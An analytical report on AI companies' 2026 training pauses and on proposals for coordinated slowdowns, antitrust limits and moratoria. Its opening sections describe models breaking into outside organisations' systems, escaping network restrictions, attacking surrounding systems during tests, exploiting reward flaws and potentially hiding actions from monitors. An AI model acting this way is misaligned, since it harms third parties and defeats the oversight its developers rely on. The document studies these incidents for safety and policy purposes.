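Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited version fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. In its main announcement, *Pacing model development in an era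 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

Anthropic had its own incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company checked more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability, and a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, but the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* dates the earliest to April, so the company had missed some of them for months. On 4 August the UK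 AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test.

Anthropic revealed its pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of those models. It had also briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests of them. Some news reports described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which makes it sound broader than it was.

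OpenAI paused training a second time after another escape. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

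| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Two weeks, probably over by 18 August; largest run on hold until 28 August | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | 20 September to 1 October |
| **Public announcement** | 18 August | 31 August | About 26 September |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run; some other work on Astra | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests on unreleased models | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
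| **What continued** | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Work on less capable models |

The September pause was the broadest of the three, but the full pause may have lasted only about a week. OpenAI said it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

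### Which company stopped first?

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's main announcement, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios presented OpenAI as the first of the two to give way. When Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later, it appeared to have followed OpenAI's example.

The dates rule this out. The two disclosures came only 13 days apart, and by the second, Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks and was mostly over. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by 10 August. Anthropic has not given a start date, but it says it acted after the incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August. So it had almost certainly already paused some training when it said no pause was required.

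Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because in mid-August Anthropic was discussing whether its models had become too capable to develop safely, while the pause dealt with flaws in the environments where it trained and tested them. But anyone comparing the two companies that week would have been misled. The reassurance itself is fairly well supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, though METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

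OpenAI, too, probably paused earlier than its announcement suggests. On 18 August it described its two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. The two companies therefore seem to have paused reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, before either had told the public. Neither pause could put much pressure on rivals while it was secret. But OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in did prompt Anthropic to search its own records.

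### Why they stopped

The incidents are the best-supported cause of the pauses, because each company paused the kind of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic stopped the type of test in which Claude had broken into other organisations. It told Axios that it had paused some training environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger barriers (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI's September pause followed directly from an escape.

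OpenAI's summer pause had a second cause. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Safety experts were already asking in July whether OpenAI had reached that threshold, according to Fortune (2026). According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to Astra. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. If the two-week pause began by 4 August, that conclusion cannot have caused it, though it would explain why the restrictions on Astra lasted longer.

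Some people in the industry credited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July for the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who posted "Pacing the frontier success story?" Roon added that next time the companies should act before "any absurd loss of control events", which implies that this time the incidents came first.

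The letter is unlikely to have caused the pauses. It asked the government for tools to slow development later, and both companies had begun slowing some work before it appeared. By 20 July OpenAI had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's restrictions after the Hugging Face break-in also predated the letter. Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, because it was creating flawed ones faster than it could check them.

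The letter may have affected how the companies described their pauses. OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement, and Anthropic discussed the letter in its own. A chief executive can more easily admit to a delay when his chief scientist and his rivals have just endorsed the idea of slowing down. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the letter also made the pauses longer.

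The evidence for staff pressure is weaker, since it rests mainly on the view of Freedman, an outsider, that more researchers would otherwise have left OpenAI. Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which gave management a reason to stop whether or not anyone threatened to resign. Politicians were also applying pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after Meta also disclosed a break-in by one of its models.

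Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A further break-in could frighten investors, but so could a long delay, so the share offerings did not clearly favour either pausing or continuing. OpenAI also regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and announcing that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking was good advertising for those products. This may explain some of the publicity, but not why the company would hold back its largest training run, which customers could not see.

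### What the pauses changed

OpenAI separated its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitored far more of what its models did during training. Anthropic built a system that detects attempts to escape a test or training environment, and moved its riskiest in-house cybersecurity tests behind stronger barriers. It also found faults in its own test set-ups that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

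In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release. It confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, restricting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had written the rule itself, and it also decided when Astra met it and when the company had done enough to continue.

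Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. The company gave the models very hard cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol did so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The pause explains at most part of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running research projects. A model may also behave better in a test designed around a famous incident than in a situation nobody has thought of.

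Anthropic has clearer evidence that time spent repairing training is useful. During its April freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. As an experiment, it later trained a model on 80 environments with such problems. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The freeze did not prevent the later incidents, and some of the break-ins may have predated it, but the experiment is a reason to think that skipping such repairs would have been worse.

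Problems remained after OpenAI's summer pause. About three weeks after the large run restarted, the September escape exposed faults in the company's network restrictions and its ability to stop a model, both of which it had just strengthened. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so this pause also benefited people outside the company.

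Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported that a review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November OpenAI began to let METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these organisations can also judge whether a pause should end, that would address a weakness of all three pauses.

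Rivals did not visibly slow down in response, and neither Google nor Meta is known to have paused training that summer. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its own pause. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it had not let the UK AI Security Institute test the model beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. A week later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we can't pause" because China would not.

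Gizmodo (2026) accused the companies of supporting a slowdown only in words while they went on training and releasing models. The criticism fits the release schedule, but it is less fair to the engineers who did stop training runs and find faults.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, an expense separate from the pause. Neither company has said how much revenue or how many customers it lost. The losses were probably small, since OpenAI's customer products stayed available throughout and customers would hardly notice a two-week delay to a model not yet on sale.

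The new safeguards may slow research more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips for that work, it can do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83 percent, as much of it. Over a year, the 17 percent reduction equals about nine weeks of work, compared with two weeks for the summer pause. This comparison is rough because the overhead varies a lot and does not apply to everything OpenAI does. Still, it suggests that a company willing to accept the slowdown from continuous monitoring could also accept an occasional two-week pause.

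The feared loss of the lead did not happen. Within days of restarting its large training run, OpenAI released the highest-scoring public model at the time. Axios reports that OpenAI also revealed on 8 September that an even stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level.

Public scores are too crude to show a delay this short. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a complete stop for that long would cost

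14 × 25/365 ≈ 1 point

and OpenAI did not stop completely. A single release in November raised the record by five points. The frontier kept advancing through the autumn, but it might have advanced slightly faster without the pauses, and nobody could tell from the scores.

### Would a longer pause go the same way?

A company that pauses training for two weeks can rely on sales of its existing models. Over a year, customers would start to compare those models with much better ones, and staff who want to work at the frontier would have time to leave. The harm to the company therefore probably grows faster than the length of the pause, and the effects of the first few weeks are a poor basis for predicting later ones.

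These pauses also did not test what happens when one company stops and the others race. The two closest rivals seem to have stopped some of the same work in the same weeks, by coincidence, so neither had much chance to get ahead. OpenAI was more exposed in September, but when the public heard about the broader halt, less than a week of it remained, too little time for a competitor to change its plans.

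These pauses were relatively easy to end, because OpenAI could find a gap in its network, close it, test the repair and resume. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more general condition, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that these arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Developers would face the full difficulty of making such an argument if a pause were meant to last until superintelligence is safe.

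Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause as a possible model. She thinks pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether companies do so voluntarily or because they have to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". His objection seems right, because each pause followed an accident and the company chose what to stop, when to tell the public and when to start again.

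Anthropic's next delay may be more informative. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company was holding back its latest frontier model for six weeks, and might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This time rivals know about the delay near its start and can decide whether to slow down or take advantage of it. If OpenAI keeps to its usual pace, the scores and sales of early 2027 should give a better idea of what a company loses by waiting alone.

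## Can companies and employees agree to slow down together?

Anthropic's six-week delay will set it back whether or not anyone else waits. A company can avoid this problem by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act only if a stated number of others or named others do the same. The company keeps training until its rivals have joined, so it never has to stop alone.

In the earlier example of two companies, the risk of catastrophe was 9 percent if neither paused, 13 percent if only the careful one did, and 4 percent if both did. A conditional promise rules out the 13 percent case. If q is the chance that the rival accepts, the risk becomes

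4q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 5q

which is below 9 percent for any q above zero. The promise is therefore worth making even to a rival that will probably refuse, as long as the company can tell whether the rival has really stopped.

### How one actor can tip a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person when people decide whether to act based on how many others already have. Suppose there are ten actors. The first acts whatever the others do, the second acts once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first actor's move brings in the second, their moves bring in the third, and eventually all ten act.

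If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first person acts alone because nobody is willing to join just one person. The average number of others that people wait for rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number who act falls from ten to one. An opinion poll would barely detect the difference between the two groups. Persuading one of the nine holdouts to act after one other person would bring in all the rest.

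A pledge can get the stalled group to act without changing anyone's conditions. Suppose a coordinator collects those conditions in advance and names a day on which all ten will act. Each actor will then have nine companions, which is enough for everyone, including the two who each wait for two others. But one outright refusal can still halve the group. If the actor who waits for five others refuses to take part, the one who needs nine companions can have only eight and drops out. That leaves too few for the one who needs eight, and actors keep dropping out until five remain.

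### A pledge for staff

A 2026 proposal applies this idea to the staff of AI companies. Employees would pledge to stop work only once enough colleagues at every laboratory had signed, and would keep working and being paid until then. Staff at a careful company would therefore not walk out while a rival's staff kept training models.

The pledge is a better option than resigning for an engineer who thinks a general stoppage would help but her own resignation would not. It also makes employees much harder to replace because they would act together, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave in 2023. However, those employees had job offers from Microsoft, and nobody has offered to employ people who stop work on frontier AI.

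The trigger is hard to set. If it is low, too few people may walk out to stop anything, and if it is high, it may never be reached. On the first evening of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a trigger of 10 percent of staff would not have been reached at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, even though the letter didn't ask signers to give up anything. A walkout is even less likely if every laboratory must reach the trigger. If four laboratories each have a 50 percent chance of reaching it independently, the chance that all four do is about 6 percent.

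A share of all employees may also be the wrong measure. A hundred people who run the largest training jobs could probably halt more work than a thousand in sales. A trigger based only on the training teams would need fewer signatures, but managers could more easily guess who had signed.

Signing is risky even if the pledge never takes effect, because a manager who sees the list learns who is prepared to walk out. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret, confirm that each signer works at the company, and publish only the totals. But a worried engineer would then not know whether the colleague she most respects had signed, even though that colleague's signature might persuade her to sign too.

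Some employees who sign an agreement to stop work may not follow through, because they would risk their salaries and unvested shares. If they suspect that others will keep working, they may do the same, which can lead still more people to back out. Employees would risk less by starting with a one-day stoppage, which would also show how many of them meant it. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but it is less clear that it would protect a stoppage over what a product might do to the public. A stoppage will also matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

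### Four versions of a joint pause

Companies could make the same kind of promise to each other. In 2023 the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing and described four versions of it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) calls it the most developed proposal of its kind. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Researchers would investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

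| Version | What makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each developer deciding for itself | A developer can ignore the pressure, especially if others do |
| Pausing agreement | A promise the developers make to each other | A member may cheat, and a court may treat the agreement as a cartel |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor tests every member's models, and one failure triggers the pause | Everything depends on the auditor, and some of the legal risk remains |
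| Legal requirement | A statute obliges developers to run tests and to pause if a model fails | A legislature has to pass it, and it may not reach foreign developers |

In Karnofsky's view, Anthropic's old promise to pause gave its staff a reason to find its models safe. Joint promises reduce this problem, because admitting a failed test puts a company at less of a disadvantage if rivals with similar models must stop too. But a company that is behind might then welcome a failure, and its competitors would have a motive to dispute the result.

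Before September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind resembled the stalled group of ten, since each had suggested that it would slow down if the others did. If each company waits for the other two, none will stop first, so they would need to agree to stop on the same day.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after two things had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And after the Hugging Face break-in, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

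He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
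- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what other parties did, but the other two steps depended on them. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming it, and he ruled out a halt.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed in public by that night, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), which also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Altman gave the most specific reply, promising that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted a shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worth accepting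 to maintain confidence in American companies. Like Amodei, he insisted that pacing development does not mean stopping it.

Not everyone supported the proposal. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal. Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Parekh does not list Zuckerberg, who had argued against delay in August, among the supporters.

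Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### The lawsuit

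On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and it seeks an injunction and triple damages (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking the government for regulation.

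The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark as part of the confirmation. The plaintiffs also cite the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A company lawyer who reads the complaint might reasonably tell executives not to raise the subject at all.

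Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff first has to show that there was an agreement. A company that decides by itself to pause is acting lawfully because it has not agreed to anything with a competitor. Rivals may copy the pause if each decides independently.

If there was an agreement, the court usually judges it under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", and the court condemns them without hearing any justification. For example, three bakeries that agree to bake less bread cannot defend themselves by arguing that eating less of it is healthier. As Felstead explains, a joint pause is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so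 a court could well treat it as illegal per se.

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

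Rivals will trust a joint pause only if it has precise terms, requires members to report failed tests, lets someone check compliance and penalises cheating. But each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what it restricts. A vague understanding is safer in court but gives companies little reason to pause. If companies use a mutual auditor, each signs its own contract, which is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products.

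In their defence, the companies in *Buist* can argue that each decided independently, that letting in evaluators does not limit output, and that their models have kept improving. Lehane's remark makes the first argument harder, though safety talks need not include a deal on speed. But any evidence that the companies never agreed to slow down is also evidence that their statements in September did less for safety.

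### How the law could allow it

The mildest remedy is official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the agencies to state in any new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop lawsuits by consumers or state attorneys general.

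Congress could go further and pass a narrow exemption for safety talks, as Amodei suggested. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who may legally discuss how fast to develop their products could use those talks to protect their profits. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. An American waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, where Constantin says there is nobody to ask for one.

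Some kinds of cooperation need a change in the law less than a pause does. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also considers joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Companies could start with these, since they do not keep any product off the market.

The cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. The law also solves the problem of who moves first, at least within one country. Governments can act quickly when they want to. Parekh recalls that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

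### What had been settled by early December

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules.

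In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed for the pace of AI development. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be difficult.

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published separate proposals for restraint within hours of each other. Amodei mainly wanted to limit how AI builds its successors. He outlined a law with a "waiting period", initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training as well as releases. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and these limits could rise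 as confidence in safety measures grew.

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given outside evaluators access, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord. The companies had not announced a common limit on the pace of development.

Anthropic did adopt its own, shorter waiting period of 14 days. Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

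| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These median estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Eli Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

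### Who would check?

A pause will not last if companies suspect each other of cheating. Inspectors have to check different things depending on what the companies promise. Anthropic said in June that a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

A halt to large training runs is probably the easiest promise to verify, because such runs occupy many thousands of chips for weeks. An inspector inside the company could compare the chips' activity with the company's records, though she would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted research and answering customers' questions. To verify a waiting period, she would need records of which model helped with which piece of research. A company might also release many small improvements and claim none of them is a significantly more capable model. Lifland's estimate for the longer waiting period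 assumes it covers every such improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

A promise to take "adequate time" is the hardest to check, because people can honestly disagree about what is adequate. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. People can also disagree about where to set the cap, but once it is set, an inspector can measure whether a company has exceeded it.

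Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators invited by a company can report what they find but cannot fine the company or order it to stop.

This objection is strong, since cheating pays whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose that secretly training through a pause is worth $10 billion to a company, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing. The penalty would have to exceed

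$10 billion ÷ 0.5 = $20 billion

to deter it. Bad publicity alone might not cost that much. A joint pause does have a penalty of its own, because a company caught cheating can expect its rivals to resume training, but this works only if they find out early enough to catch up.

The evaluators could still be very useful before any government has such powers. If they confirm that a company has stopped, its rivals have one less reason to keep going. They could also practise on small promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, before anyone relies on them to verify a larger one. Eventually, someone will need the authority to make contested decisions. Amodei would give that authority to the government, under a process designed to prevent arbitrary judgements. Lifland expects disputes whatever the process, but prefers government authority to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

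### Companies outside the agreement

How much delay a joint pause can achieve depends on who has not joined. If all the American frontier developers stop, the delay depends on their lead over the nearest outsider. They are about three months ahead of the best open-weight model and, in Amodei's view, rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Slowing down instead of stopping does not escape this limit. Suppose the members of an agreement are six months ahead and reduce their speed by half while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders draw level after 12 months. By then the members have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months of delay. If they had stopped completely, the outsiders would have drawn level after six months, and the delay would again have been six months. In general, if members work at a fraction s of full speed,

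time until outsiders draw level = lead ÷ (1 − s)

and the delay gained by then always equals the lead. Slower progress spreads the delay over a longer period, which could help safety researchers because they would have newer models to study.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead he describes, but he also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Both are possible only if China also slows down, by agreement or because it lacks chips. For this reason, Amodei wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

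Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

A US company that stayed out could break an agreement sooner than a foreign one. If Meta stayed out and was two months behind, the other companies could delay by only two months before it caught up. A joint pause would also make staying out more rewarding, since customers and investors might move to the one company still improving its models. An agreement would still be useful, because a delay of three to six months is longer than any frontier developer has managed alone, and some safety work needs no more time than that.

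### Did one essay move the industry?

One person seems to have set off a cascade on 12 September. Amodei wrote an essay in the morning, and by night the heads of three rival companies had agreed with him. Altman matched a specific commitment the same day. According to Amodei, the White House accord, signed 17 days after the essay, also encouraged steps of this kind across the industry.

But most of those who replied had little reason left to wait. Amodei's company and Altman's had both endorsed the July letter, from which Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier", and both had paused some training over the summer. Coxon had resigned four days before the essay. The day after he resigned, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's own pleas for a slowdown. Altman had also told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work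 and hoped that rivals would follow (*Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, Free Press Journal). If Lehane is right, the three leading companies had been talking for weeks.

Without the essay, Altman or someone else might well have made a similar proposal before the end of the year. The essay therefore probably brought public agreement forward and put outside evaluators at the centre of it. The evidence is strongest for the effect on evaluators, because OpenAI promised within hours to match that commitment. However, OpenAI had already set a precedent by bringing in METR to investigate the break-in.

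Amodei also had advantages that few people share. He runs one of the two leading companies, so he could carry out the first step of his plan himself, and his rivals had a commercial reason to look at least as responsible as he did. Altman probably would not have replied the same day to an engineer who posted the same three steps. Even Amodei got quick results only on the step that each company could take on its own. Eleven weeks later, he and Altman were still publishing different plans for the other steps.

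## Does political support for a moratorium lead to one?

A law could bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, so many campaigners want a moratorium, which is a ban that lasts for a set time or until set conditions are met. To get one, they have to turn public opinion into organised pressure, win over elected officials, pass a law, extend it to other countries by agreement, and make sure someone enforces it. By early December 2026, three American states had passed laws on how frontier developers report risks, and voters had restricted data centres in dozens of places, but no country had limited how capable an AI system its companies may train.

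### What the campaigners want

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every UN member to sign a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. One proposed test of a system's power is whether its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Leading models passed that threshold long ago, so the treaty would prevent developers from training another model as strong as those they sell today.

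In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could hold more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models.

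The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, because better methods would erode a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the time until a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today is

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

The AI Futures Project published a different plan in July 2026. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, the two governments take joint control of chip production, trace the chips that already exist, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit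 that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts and use AIs of that level to work on alignment.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The best models of late 2026 arguably do that already, so the bill might ban products now on sale. Casar does not seem to intend this, since he said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

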